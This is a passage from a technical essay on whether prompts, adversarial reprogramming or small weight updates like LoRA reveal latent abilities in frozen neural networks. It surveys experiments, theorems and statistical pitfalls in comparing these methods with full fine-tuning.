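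The prefixes were six positions long. Only 64 hard prefixes are possible at that length, so the researchers tried them all. They also trained three kinds of soft prefix. The most flexible was a soft prompt of six 128-dimensional vectors in the embedding space. For comparison, they trained the weights with five methods, including full fine-tuning and, for the Transformer, rank-four LoRA.

| Network before tuning | Target | Soft prompt | Weight training |
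|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained Transformer | One coin | Optimal | Very good with most methods |
| Pretrained LSTM | One coin | Optimal | Very good with most methods |
| Pretrained Transformer | Two-coin mixture | Improved, but not optimal | Optimal with full tuning or LoRA |
| Pretrained LSTM | Two-coin mixture | Improved, but not optimal | Optimal with full tuning and some smaller changes |
| Untrained Transformer | Two-coin mixture or random coins | Nearly optimal up to 50 flips | LoRA very effective |
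| Untrained LSTM | Two-coin mixture or random coins | Very little effect | Better than soft prompting |

For the single coin, the soft prompt was the only prefix to reach optimal performance. It beat the best hard prompt of the same length even though the model could already predict the flips of such a coin, so soft vectors can evidently put the network into a state that six real flips can't. For the mixture, lengthening the soft prompt to 25 positions did not close the gap, so the limit wasn't just a lack of parameters.

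The model failed on the mixture even though it could predict either coin, because no prompt limited it to those two possibilities. A failed prompt can therefore mean that the model assigns the wrong probabilities to tasks it can already do, and weight training can change those probabilities.

Six trained vectors made the untrained Transformer a good predictor of coin flips, so, like the random LeNet, it did well without any latent capability. Genewein and colleagues conclude that fairly complex algorithms are "easily available in the untrained net", but keeping track of heads and tails is easy for attention, which naturally averages over earlier positions. The predictions got worse quickly after 50 flips, which suggests that what the prompt produced was tied to the training length. A pretrained network with a soft prompt for one coin lost little accuracy up to 200 flips.

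Language tasks seem to leave much less room for this. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used prefixes to test what information language models contain. With a randomly initialised GPT-2, the prefixes barely beat always guessing the most common class and did worse than conventional probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's activations. With the pretrained GPT-2, they matched or beat the probes. A test of latency needs this contrast between the random and pretrained models. The prefixes had still learned which class was most common, as optimised prompts for factual recall also can, so scores should be compared with that baseline rather than with chance.

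### Theorems for and against

Several theorems say that prompts can make a frozen transformer compute almost anything. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, build an attention head that can approximate any continuous function f on a sphere. Each prefix vector stores a point pₖ on the sphere together with the value the function should have there. The head then outputs a weighted average,

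$$h(x) = \frac{\sum_k e^{\lambda\, x \cdot p_k} f(p_k)}{\sum_k e^{\lambda\, x \cdot p_k}}$$

in which points near x count most. A larger λ makes the average more local, and more points make it more accurate. The frozen head contributes only a way of looking values up, while the prefix contains the function itself, so this is teaching by any reasonable definition.

It is also extremely inefficient. The proof's bound on the prefix length grows in proportion to 1/ε raised to the power 10 + 14m + 4m², where ε is the error and m is the dimension of the sphere. At m = 8, the smallest dimension the theorem covers, the exponent is 378, so halving the error multiplies the bound by more than 10¹¹³. A better proof might lower the bound. Petrov and colleagues chose the head's weights by hand and think pretraining on real data is unlikely to produce them.

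Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, show that the weights don't need to be special. A single attention layer with random weights can approximate any function in a broad class of smooth functions, given the right soft prompt, which they calculate by solving linear equations. The prompted layer again averages stored values, with a trade-off between the length of the prompt, the size of its vectors and the width of the layer. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves a related result about computation, that a single finite transformer can compute any computable function when given the right prompt for that function.

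Other theorems show limits to prompt tuning. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) prove in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* that, under mild assumptions, for a given one-layer transformer there is a dataset of two examples that no prompt of any length can fit. Both examples end in the same token but require different outputs there. Because the token is the same, the prompt's contribution to its attention output points in the same direction for both, and the examples are chosen so that no single direction can correct both.

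In their experiments on such datasets, adding more soft tokens eventually stopped reducing the error, while a rank-two LoRA on the feed-forward layer brought it almost to zero. The result covers only one layer, but Wang and colleagues also prove limits for deeper networks under stricter conditions on the weights and the size of the prompt.

These results don't contradict each other. The first kind shows that some transformer has a prompt for every function, while the second shows that a particular transformer may have functions that no prompt can produce. Hsu and Lai's random weights make the first kind of transformer less unusual, but it still needs a suitable layer, and the prompt may have to be very long or large. Nobody has worked out which functions a soft prompt can produce in a real pretrained model.

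### What hard prompts can't do

Hard prompts are more limited than soft prompts because a fixed vocabulary allows only a finite number of them at any given length. With a vocabulary of ten tokens, there are ten billion ways to assign an output token to each input token, and one hard token can select at most ten of them. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov and colleagues construct a transformer in which one soft token can select any of the ten billion. Real models can also use some of this extra capacity. Trying all 32,000 tokens as a one-token prompt for LLaMA-7B gave 24,426 different completions, while training a single soft token produced at least 46,812 different ten-token sequences.

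Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) extend this in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* to prompts whose length is at most polynomial in the length of the answers. They prove that for some sets of questions, no fixed transformer can give every possible set of answers with such prompts at a given level of error. If a model fails without a prompt, adding one much shorter than the task usually doesn't help. Very long prompts tend to outweigh the question, so the model gives the same answer to all questions of the same length that end in the same token. Prompts of roughly the same length as the task avoid both problems.

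They also prove that finding the best hard prompt is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to find it in polynomial time. Deciding whether a good enough prompt exists is NP-complete even for a single question and answer. These are worst-case results, and prompts for ordinary tasks may be much easier to find. But an unsuccessful search is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, unless the search covers every possibility, as it does with the 64 coin prefixes.

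### What a successful prompt shows

A successful soft prompt shows that the frozen network can do the task from a suitable starting state. In a large language model, this usually means much of the necessary processing was already there, because a prompt has limited control over how tokens interact. Petrov and colleagues (2024) propose that soft prompts mostly change how the model processes individual tokens and rely on pretrained attention to combine them. If so, the model could still learn something new through prompt tuning when its existing attention patterns are adequate for the task.

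The number of trained parameters doesn't rule out that prompt tuning teaches a new skill. A 100-token soft prompt for the largest T5 has 409,600 parameters, about nine times as many as a LeNet that learns to recognise digits from scratch. Attackers have also used trained inputs to make image classifiers perform tasks their designers never intended, so freezing the weights doesn't guarantee that prompt tuning only selects an existing skill.

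A hard prompt is better evidence of a latent capability than a soft prompt of the same length, mainly because it can hold much less information. Ten hard tokens contain at most 150 bits, too few to store the answers to a thousand four-choice questions, which would take 2,000 bits. Ten soft tokens for the largest T5 have a nominal capacity of more than 650,000 bits. A hard prompt also uses the kind of input the model saw in pretraining, and people can read it to check whether it explains the task or gives away answers. The soft prompts that Lester and colleagues trained were mostly unreadable.

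The length of a hard prompt still matters, because one that contains a textbook chapter or hundreds of worked examples can supply what the model lacked. If a short hard prompt works, the ability was very probably latent, but it may also be latent when none works. The coin experiments show that even the best short hard prompt can fall short when pretraining has taught the model everything the task requires.

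## Repurposing a frozen network through its inputs

A soft prompt usually gets a language model to do another language task. Adversarial reprogramming uses trained inputs to make a frozen network do a very different kind of task, such as getting a photo classifier to count squares. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) introduced it as an attack. Someone might send altered images to an online photo service to make its classifier solve CAPTCHAs at the owner's expense. Researchers who use the technique for ordinary adaptation call it model reprogramming.

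If f is the frozen network, the reprogrammed network computes

$$h_{\text{out}}\big(f(h_{\text{in}}(x))\big)$$

The input map h_in turns an input for the new task into one that f accepts, and the output map h_out translates f's answer into an answer for the new task. Either map can have trained parameters. Success on the new task is evidence about f only if the two maps couldn't have done the task without f.

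### Counting squares with a photograph classifier

Elsayed and colleagues used six networks that sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Each counting image was 36 pixels wide and had one to ten white squares on a four-by-four grid. They put it in the centre of a frame 299 pixels wide and trained the colours of the frame, which was the same for every image:

$$X_{\text{adv}} = \tilde{X} + \tanh(W \odot M)$$

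X̃ is the small image padded to full size, and W holds the trained numbers. M is 0 in the centre and 1 elsewhere, so multiplying by it entry by entry prevents the program from covering the squares. The tanh function limits each value to between −1 and 1. The frame has about 264,000 trained numbers. The output map has no trained numbers because the researchers decided in advance that "tench" would mean one square, "white shark" three and "ostrich" ten.

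Adding a constant to the input has the same effect as changing the first layer's biases. In a linear network, this would only add a constant to each class's score, whatever the image, so the program couldn't change how the network processes the squares. Reprogramming therefore depends on nonlinear units, whose response to the image changes when the program shifts their inputs.

These are the test accuracies, including results for the MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs:

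| Network | Counting | MNIST | MNIST, shuffled pixels | CIFAR-10 | MNIST, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 99.9% | 97.5% | 97.1% | 69.1% | 45.4% |
| Inception V4 | 99.99% | 96.5% | 97.2% | 66.8% | 18.6% |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 99.9% | 97.4% | 96.8% | 67.2% | 11.4% |
| ResNet V2 152 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 96.9% | 62.1% | 10.3% |
| ResNet V2 101 | 98.4% | 96.6% | 96.8% | 63.0% | 17.6% |
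| ResNet V2 50 | 99.7% | 95.0% | 97.2% | 58.6% | 93.3% |

The shuffled digits test whether the programs reuse visual features. A digit with scrambled pixels looks like static, so features that detect edges or curves in photographs shouldn't help much, yet accuracy hardly changed, and it rose in four networks. Elsayed and colleagues conclude that transfer of knowledge from photographs to digits doesn't explain their results. The networks seem to have served as general-purpose nonlinear functions. But training on ImageNet still seems to matter, since five of the six networks did badly with random weights (last column). The researchers suspected a mundane cause for the poor results, such as badly scaled weights.

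### When one program can serve every image

A single program has to work for every image, so it helps to know how far the images agree about what it should be. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*, analyse this with a linear approximation. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on image i with respect to the program's pixels, and g the average over all images. For a program δ,

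$$L(\delta) \approx L(0) + \delta \cdot g$$

If each entry of δ must lie between −1 and 1, the best choice is −1 wherever g is positive and +1 wherever it is negative. This lowers the loss by the sum of the absolute values of g's entries, so reprogramming should work better when the program has many pixels and the images' gradients don't cancel. Zheng and colleagues measure cancellation with

$$r = \frac{\lVert g \rVert_1}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert g_i \rVert_1}$$

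Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. The alignment r is 1 if no two images' gradients have opposite signs at any pixel, and 0 if the gradients cancel completely. The paper's further claim that r is 1 whenever the gradients are orthogonal is mistaken, since (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal and give r = 0.5.

They tested 14 combinations of network, original training and new task. These are the results for AlexNet, an early image classifier:

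| Original training | New task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | r before | r after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Chinese digits | 2.5% | 97.2% | 19.3% | 19.4% |
| ImageNet | MNIST | 11.6% | 90.1% | 29.0% | 18.8% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 9.3% | 46.0% | 13.6% | 11.3% |
| MNIST | Chinese digits | 12.8% | 49.1% | 14.5% | 9.1% |
| Chinese digits | MNIST | 9.9% | 21.8% | 92.1% | 5.3% |
| None | Chinese digits | 9.0% | 28.7% | 6.7% | 6.4% |
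| None | MNIST | 11.8% | 20.5% | 5.0% | 6.0% |

Similarity between the old and new tasks didn't make reprogramming easier. A network that could read Chinese digits was about as hard to reprogram for MNIST as an untrained one, while a network trained on photographs reached 90% accuracy. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a network trained on a small, simple dataset learns a simple function, which limits what a program can make it do. Program size had a smaller effect. Shrinking the program from 224 pixels wide to 64 lowered the ImageNet-trained AlexNet's accuracy on MNIST from 90.1% to 76.5%.

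Across the 14 tasks, accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 with alignment after reprogramming, but no significant correlation with alignment before it. This makes alignment a disappointing predictor of success, because the useful value is available only after training the program. The 92.1% in the table probably arises because the network put nearly all the padded digits in one class, so nearly every gradient pointed towards making that class less likely. Following those gradients lowers the loss without distinguishing the digits.

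### Random networks, with a proof and a repair

Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, prove that some random networks can be reprogrammed almost perfectly. Their network has d inputs and k hidden units:

$$N(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j \cdot x)$$

All the weights are random. The task is to tell apart two classes centred on opposite corners of a d-dimensional cube, φ and −φ, when noise has flipped many of each example's coordinates. The output should be positive for the φ class and negative for the −φ class. A unit is helpful if aⱼ(wⱼ · φ) is positive, because it then tends to push the output in the right direction when active. About half the units are helpful by chance.

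The program p silences the others. It satisfies wⱼ · p = 0 for every helpful unit, leaving it alone, and for every unhelpful unit

$$w_j \cdot p = -\sqrt{d/|K^-|}$$

where |K⁻| is the number of unhelpful units. That is k equations in d unknowns, which almost surely have a solution if k is at most d. With limits on the size and noisiness of the data, expected accuracy approaches 100% as d grows. The proofs about training only biases use the same trick of switching off unwanted random units, and here the program does it from outside the network.

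Training can also make a network harder to reprogram. Englert and Lazić consider training data in which examples of the same class point in broadly similar directions and examples of opposite classes don't. After long enough training on such data, every unit that still matters points in one of two directions. On a range of new tasks, accuracy then approaches chance as the number of inputs grows, whatever the program. Real datasets rarely satisfy the theorem's assumptions, but the theorem might help explain why training on Chinese digits helped AlexNet so little. It also means that a failed reprogramming gives little evidence about whether the training taught the network anything.

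Their experiments suggest a simple reason for the earlier failures on untrained networks. Batch normalisation layers rescale activations using means and variances recorded during training. In an untrained network, standard software sets the means to 0 and the variances to 1, so the layers leave the activations unchanged. Englert and Lazić passed 50 images of random noise through each random network to record more suitable values, then froze the network and trained programs for MNIST. Accuracy rose from the 45.4% reported by Elsayed and colleagues to 90.2% on Inception V3, from 17.6% to 90.9% on ResNet V2 101, and from 10.3% to 72.0% on ResNet V2 152. An EfficientNet reached 91.8%, compared with 11.8% for the untrained EfficientNet tested by Zheng and colleagues.

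Normalisation may not explain all of the improvement, because the input method also changed. These figures come from stretching each digit to full size and blending it faintly with the program, at a weight of about 4.6%, while the earlier experiments put a small digit inside a frame. Either way, training on ImageNet seems to add much less than it first appeared to. For three of the four networks that appear in both papers, the trained version was only six or seven percentage points better than the repaired random one.

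### In what sense square counting was latent

In the counting experiment, the frame is the same for every image, and the researchers chose the output labels arbitrarily before training, so the frozen classifier must have done all the computation that depended on the squares. If a capability is latent whenever some fixed input brings it out, then counting was latent in the classifier, but digit recognition is also latent in an Inception network with random weights.

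If a latent capability must instead be stored in the weights, the evidence here is weak. The frame has nearly six times as many trained parameters as the LeNet from the intrinsic-dimension experiments, which learns to recognise digits from scratch with 44,426 weights. Counting these squares is also fairly easy, because they are all the same size and the total brightness of the image should give the answer. A feature that merely responds to brightness would be a good start.

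The 99.9% accuracy also does not show much generalisation. If the squares look identical, there are only 58,650 ways to place one to ten of them on sixteen positions. Training used millions of examples, so it probably covered nearly all of these arrangements.

Random networks would be the natural control, but Elsayed and colleagues tested them only on MNIST. Until someone repeats the counting task on a properly normalised random network, it is safest to say that the classifier contained nonlinear features that a program could use to count. It is not known whether those features came from training on photographs.

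### How much the output map contributes

Ye, Chen and Liu (2026), in *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming*, separate the work of the two maps for networks that reveal only their chosen label. Let E* be the lowest error any method could achieve on the new task. After an input map g, let E_any(g) be the error with the best possible relabelling of the network's outputs, and E_allowed(g) the error with the best relabelling the experimenter permits. Even with unlimited data, reprogramming falls short of E* by

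$$\min_g \Big\{ \big[E_{\text{any}}(g) - E^*\big] + \big[E_{\text{allowed}}(g) - E_{\text{any}}(g)\big] \Big\}$$

The first bracket is the information lost when the network gives the same label to inputs that need different answers, and no output map can recover it. The second is the further loss from restricting the output map.

One demonstration uses networks trained on upright digits. The new task is to classify digits rotated by 90 degrees as odd or even. The input map can apply one of four rotations, and the output map can mark each of the ten digit labels as odd or even. With both maps, a small LeNet had an error rate of 0.6% after 50 examples. Its error rate was 35.4% with 3,200 examples but no rotation, and 33.5% with rotation but an output map that could only split the digits into high and low. An untrained LeNet with both full maps had an error rate of 50.8%.

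This is a much better case of elicitation than counting squares. Four rotations and 1,024 relabellings allow only 4,096 combinations, so the trained maps contain at most 12 bits, far too few to store a digit recogniser. The random network also failed. However, the latent ability was reading digits, not judging parity, because the output map specified which digits are odd in ten bits.

The output map can do far more when it can use every class score. In *You Only Reprogram Once*, Li, Ansari and colleagues (2026) left the input program untrained and fitted a linear map from a ResNet-18's 1,000 ImageNet scores to the new classes. They calculated the map in one pass over the data, using the average scores for each class and the variation within classes. In the experiments that overlaid a program on the image, this method's accuracy averaged 69.1% over twelve datasets. The best earlier output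 map that needed no gradient training averaged 50.7%, even with a program trained for 200 epochs, and a linear map trained jointly with the program averaged 60.8%.

On CIFAR-10, Elsayed and colleagues got at most 69.1% accuracy from much stronger networks, while the new linear map got 86.9% from ResNet-18. Some of the difference probably comes from enlarging the images, but the arbitrary labels must also have lowered the earlier accuracy. A photograph classifier has learned a good deal about cats and trucks, and an output map that uses only ten unrelated classes, mostly fish, discards most of that information.

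Training the program still helped when the new images were unlike photographs of objects. On SVHN, a set of house-number images, twenty epochs of training raised accuracy from 60.6% to 84.7%, and on traffic signs accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.5%. But a trained linear map is also a classifier, with about 100,000 parameters when there are 100 classes. Its success shows that the scores contain useful information, but measuring how much of that information came from pretraining would require fitting the same map to a random network's scores.

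### When the input map might do all the work

Reprogramming also works across very different kinds of data. Englert and Lazić cite work that used ImageNet classifiers to classify DNA sequences and the sentiment and topic of texts. Others have used speech models to classify time series. These transfers may not show latent ability, because they need an input map that converts one kind of data into another, and a flexible enough map could solve the task itself. For example, the map might learn to recognise a gene and then output an image of a goldfish, so that the frozen network only has to classify the goldfish.

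The dispute over time-series forecasting shows that this worry is a practical one. Time-LLM cuts a series of measurements into short patches, and a trained attention layer expresses each patch in terms of word embeddings. A frozen language model processes the result, and a trained linear layer turns its output into a forecast. In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) took this and two similar systems and either removed the language model or replaced it with a single small attention layer or transformer block, trained from scratch with the rest of the system.

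Across 13 datasets and two measures of error, at least one of these three substitutes beat Time-LLM in each of the 26 comparisons. At least one beat CALF in 22 and OneFitsAll in 19. With four models in each comparison, we would expect the original to come first only six or seven times if the language model made no difference. OneFitsAll's seven wins are about what chance predicts, but Time-LLM never came first, which suggests that its frozen language model hurt its performance.

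Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, reply that such tests are too small and too close to the training data. They trained on 55 datasets together and tested on ten of these and on seven new ones. A frozen GPT-2 with pretrained weights beat one with random weights on all 17. This comparison is misleading by itself, because removing the network also beat random weights on all 17. A frozen random network apparently interferes with the trained parts around it. The pretrained network was the best of the three options on six of the ten datasets used in training and six of the seven new ones.

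In *LLMODE* (2026), which forecasts measurements across regions, trainable replacements for the frozen language model did about as well as it did in regions seen during training, but much worse in new ones. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (2026) reports that a pretrained GPT-2 generally forecast chaotic systems better than a randomly initialised transformer with the same input pathway. So the frozen model probably contributes something, mostly on unfamiliar data, while the trained maps can learn familiar series without it. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that these comparisons isolate the language model only if everything else stays the same, including preprocessing and tuning effort.

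The result can also depend on the length of training. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) compares pretrained and random language models as they learn to forecast. After 128 steps of training LoRA adapters on the attention layers, the forecast error was 20.1 with pretrained weights and 154.5 with random ones. By step 4,096, the two had reached similar errors in every training set-up. An experimenter who stopped early would have credited pretraining with an ability that the random model could also learn.

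## Making the comparison with full fine-tuning fair

The sufficiency test begins by comparing a small update with full fine-tuning, and either training run can go badly for reasons unrelated to the model's existing abilities. A latent ability can look absent because the small update trained badly. If full fine-tuning trains badly, the small update can appear to match it while bringing out only part of what the task needs.

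### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines published probably the most careful comparison, *LoRA Without Regret*, in September 2025. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with full fine-tuning and with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512, and tried a range of learning rates in every condition. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. A rate that is too low leaves the model barely changed by the end of training, while one that is too high makes the steps overshoot, and performance can collapse.

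In the main supervised experiments, the models made one pass through either Tulu3, a set of instruction-following examples, or part of OpenThoughts3, a set of reasoning examples. They were scored by log loss, which measures how well a model predicts the text, not how many questions it answers correctly. High-rank LoRA improved at nearly the same pace as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank LoRA kept up at first, then fell behind, and the lower the rank, the sooner it did. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but did worse on datasets too large for the adapter.

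Thinking Machines showed that even rank-one LoRA adapters matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning with Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and MATH. They chose Llama because Qwen's pretraining included data that improves its maths. On DeepMath, a larger and harder set of problems, Qwen3-8B learned almost identically with full fine-tuning and with LoRA at different ranks.

These results support the first premise of the sufficiency test, that a small update can match full fine-tuning, but they provide little evidence about whether the ability was latent. A rank-one adapter for the 8B Llama has about 3 million parameters, while Thinking Machines estimate that the rewards in the MATH run supplied only about 320,000 bits of information. The adapter could store all of that information, so we should expect it to match full fine-tuning whether training elicited the ability or taught it.

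The matches also depended on how the experimenters set up LoRA. Its best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. It also did worse with large batches, where many examples contribute to each training step. On 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, LoRA fell further behind full fine-tuning as the batch grew, and raising the rank didn't help, so the adapter's capacity was probably not the problem. Thinking Machines suspect that a product of two matrices is harder to optimise than a single matrix. Large batches therefore make a latent ability look less accessible than it is. Using small batches avoids this without putting either method at a disadvantage, because both did best with them.

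The comparison also depends on which layers get adapters. Hu and colleagues originally put them only on attention matrices, and many later papers did the same. In the Thinking Machines experiments, rank-256 adapters on the attention matrices of Llama-3.1-8B did worse than rank-128 adapters on its feed-forward layers, although both had about 250 million parameters. Attention-only adapters can succeed, as when Akgül and colleagues used them to copy reinforcement-trained models. But if they fail, an evaluator should try adapters on the feed-forward layers before concluding that the model lacks the ability.

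Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, found that LoRA can also fail when the adapter is too large. They trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on the hardest DeepMath problems, using the same training protocol at every rank. Accuracy was 79.3% at rank 1, 77.3% at rank 32, 73.1% at rank 64, and 4.7% at rank 128. A rank-128 adapter can represent any rank-one update by leaving its other directions unused, so it had enough capacity, and training must have failed to find a solution that was available.

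Doubling the batch size made rank 64 collapse too, though it also halved the number of training steps. Thinking Machines saw no such collapse, and Kazakov and Javat attribute the difference to a combination of batch size, training length and learning-rate schedule. An evaluator can check for a collapse by testing several ranks. If a larger adapter does much worse than a smaller one, the larger adapter's score is evidence about the training settings, not the model's abilities.

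### How a learning rate can make or break a match

Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, surveyed 64 papers on variants of LoRA and found that 46 used a fixed learning rate. When they tuned the rate separately for plain LoRA and nine variants, all ten reached similar peak scores, within 1 to 2%. An untuned rate can create a large difference. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports that at a very low rate, one variant scored 64.1% on GSM8K and plain LoRA scored 52.8%, mainly because plain LoRA's gradients start much smaller, so it had hardly trained.

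The same problem affects comparisons with full fine-tuning. The LoRA scores below are Lee and colleagues' results for Gemma-3-1B on maths problems. For illustration, suppose that full fine-tuning gives the same scores at a tenth of the learning rate, and that the untuned model scores 5%.

| LoRA learning rate | Full learning rate | LoRA score | Full score (supposed) | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
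| 0.000063 | 0.000063 | 13.2% | 20.5% | 53% |
| 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 17.5% | 13.3% | 151% |
| 0.00063 | 0.000063 | 20.5% | 20.5% | 100% |

Only the last row compares both methods at their best. In the first row, the shared learning rate is too low for LoRA, so about half the ability looks missing. In the second, the rate is too high for full fine-tuning, so LoRA appears to recover far more than the whole gap. The methods would tie at around 17% at some learning rate between those two, and an experimenter who used it would report a perfect match between two badly tuned models. This could happen even if full fine-tuning had a much higher peak.

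Ten times the full fine-tuning learning rate is a sensible starting point for LoRA, but it doesn't replace a search over learning rates. Thinking Machines fitted a ratio of 9.8 across 14 Llama and Qwen models, and suggest about 15 for runs of under roughly 100 steps. They have no adequate theory of why the ratio should be ten.

*Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) derives how the best learning rate, η, should change with a layer's width, n. Suppose each step changes every trained weight by about η. In full fine-tuning, each output adds up n of these changes and moves by about ηn, so η should be proportional to 1/n to keep the movement moderate. In the usual LoRA set-up, B starts at zero and the adapter's output is divided by its rank. After a step, the entries of B are about η, and they multiply a change of about ηn from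 A. The output moves by about η²n, so η can be proportional to 1/√n.

This predicts that the ratio between the two best learning rates grows with the width of the model, but Thinking Machines found that it did not. The ratio also depends on how the adapter is initialized. When Chen and colleagues initialized B randomly and A to zero, and didn't divide the update by the rank, LoRA and full fine-tuning had the same best learning rate in most models. An evaluator should therefore search for the best learning rate separately for each method, widening the range until performance drops on both sides of the best rate.

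### Too little room and too much noise

If the untuned model already does well, a small change in any score can greatly change the gap recovered:

| Untuned | Restricted | Full | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 91% | 92% | 75% |
| 88% | 92% | 91% | 133% |
| 88% | 90% | 93% | 40% |
| 28% | 90% | 93% | 95% |

Neither fine-tuned score varies by more than two points across the first three rows. On a test of 500 questions, a score of 92% has a standard error of 1.2 points from the choice of questions alone, so these rows might all describe the same models. This is also why the disputed untuned GSM8K score in the thirteen-parameter experiments matters so much.

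An adapter can also match full fine-tuning because the benchmark is too easy. If both methods answer nearly every question correctly, the scores won't reflect any further advantage full fine-tuning might have. A harder benchmark fixes this, provided full fine-tuning still improves the model's score on it. No adapter that Kazakov and Javat tried brought Llama-3.1-8B above 4% on their hardest problems, and a tie at that level would be very weak evidence that two methods are equally effective.

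Scores on small tests such as AIME24, which has 30 questions, are noisy. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models with 20 random seeds each, which changed the random choices made while generating answers but not the weights. It found that a model's score could vary by up to 15 points on AIME24 and 13 on AMC23.

Averaging over several answers to each question reduces the noise from sampling. When *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) repeated its evaluation with the same model, scores averaged over eight answers had a standard deviation of 2.0 points on AIME24 and 0.9 on AMC23. Averaging doesn't remove the noise from training, however. Measuring that requires retraining the model with different seeds, as *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) did with 7B models.

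Picking the best of several noisy results inflates the score on average. If seven learning rates were equally good and their scores varied with a standard deviation of two points, the best of the seven would on average be 2.7 points too high. A method given more attempts gets a bigger boost. The evaluator should choose the settings on separate validation questions, give both methods the same number of attempts, and then retrain with new seeds for the final comparison.

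### Gains that come from something else

Format learning usually inflates gap recovered. Suppose a model scores 10% because it rarely puts its answers in the required box, but would score 60% if the grader accepted its answers in any form. A small update brings it to 70% and full fine-tuning to 80%. The update has recovered 86% of the gap if the baseline is 10%, but only half if the baseline is 60%. The evaluator should give the untuned model a good prompt with worked examples, accept any clear statement of the answer, and use the resulting score as the baseline.

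*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of training methods for reasoning, reports that a random training signal can raise the scores of Qwen models but not those of Llama or OLMo models. A random signal contains no information about the right answers, so the gain must come from something the model already had. This is strong evidence that something was latent, but it may be only a habit of answering in a particular way, which both the adapter and full fine-tuning will appear to recover. Training the same adapter on random rewards measures how much of the gain is unrelated to the task.

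Contaminated test data also make an adapter more likely to match full fine-tuning, and may explain some of Qwen's success with tiny adapters. *One Symptom, Three Levers* reports that some models can complete half of the AIME 2024 problems from memory but fail on benchmarks released after their training data ended. An evaluator can check for this by comparing how much of the gap the adapter recovers on problems released before and after that date.

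Finally, the small update may be larger than reported. Encoder models such as RoBERTa need a new output head for each classification task, and experimenters often train it in full without counting it. The standard head for RoBERTa-base has about 590,000 weights, more than three times as many as a rank-one adapter on all the linear layers beneath it. The head can therefore supply part of the ability that the experimenter credits to the adapter. The parameter count should include the head, and the baseline should be a frozen model with a trained head, as in the BitFit experiments.

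Training a head alongside the adapters can affect which learning rate works best. Chen and colleagues suspect this is why the best rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning differed slightly for RoBERTa-large, an exception to their general result.

### Why "no significant difference" isn't a match

Many papers say that two methods perform equally well because a statistical test found no significant difference between them. With only two or three runs per method, that result is almost guaranteed unless the difference is huge. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, recommend reversing the burden of proof. The test starts from the assumption that the methods differ by at least some margin δ, and the data have to show otherwise:

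1. Before the experiment, choose δ, the largest difference that would be too small to matter.
2. Train each method several times with different seeds, and treat each run's score as one observation.
3. Calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the average scores.
4. Declare a match only if the whole interval lies between −δ and δ.

If R and F are the average scores after restricted and full fine-tuning, s is the standard deviation between runs, and n is the number of runs, the interval is

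$$R - F \pm t\sqrt{\frac{s_R^2}{n_R} + \frac{s_F^2}{n_F}}$$

where t comes from the t-distribution. This is equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin, and statisticians call the procedure TOST.

Suppose restricted fine-tuning averages 84% and full fine-tuning 85%, each with a standard deviation of one point between runs, and the margin is two points.

| Runs per method | 95% interval | Significant difference? | 90% interval | Match within two points? |
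|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −5.3 to 3.3 | No | −3.9 to 1.9 | Not shown |
| 5 | −2.5 to 0.5 | No | −2.2 to 0.2 | Not shown |
| 10 | −1.9 to −0.1 | Yes | −1.8 to −0.2 | Yes |

The ordinary test detects a difference only when there is plenty of data, so an experimenter who wants to report a match does best by running fewer experiments. With TOST, more runs make a real match easier to establish. Here, ten runs show that full fine-tuning is slightly better, but by too little to matter.

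This can take many training runs. Knopov and Shvai apply the test to an earlier comparison of two image-model training methods, whose scores were within 0.006 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1. With a margin of 0.01 and two runs each, the test had about a 3% chance of confirming a match. Raising that chance to 80% would have required twelve runs per method, even if the methods were identical. Adding test questions doesn't reduce the variation between training runs, and if every run answers the same questions, the conclusion applies only to that set of questions.

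The equivalence margin should depend on how much full fine-tuning improves on the untuned model. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of five percentage points to test whether models near the ceiling are equivalent. In the thirteen-parameter experiments, full fine-tuning gained only 3.5 points on GSM8K, so under a five-point margin even the untuned model could count as matching the fully fine-tuned one.

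For the sufficiency test, only a shortfall counts against the small update, so a one-sided test is enough. If U is the untuned score and the experimenter requires 90% of the gap, the test is whether

$$R - 0.9F - 0.1U > 0$$

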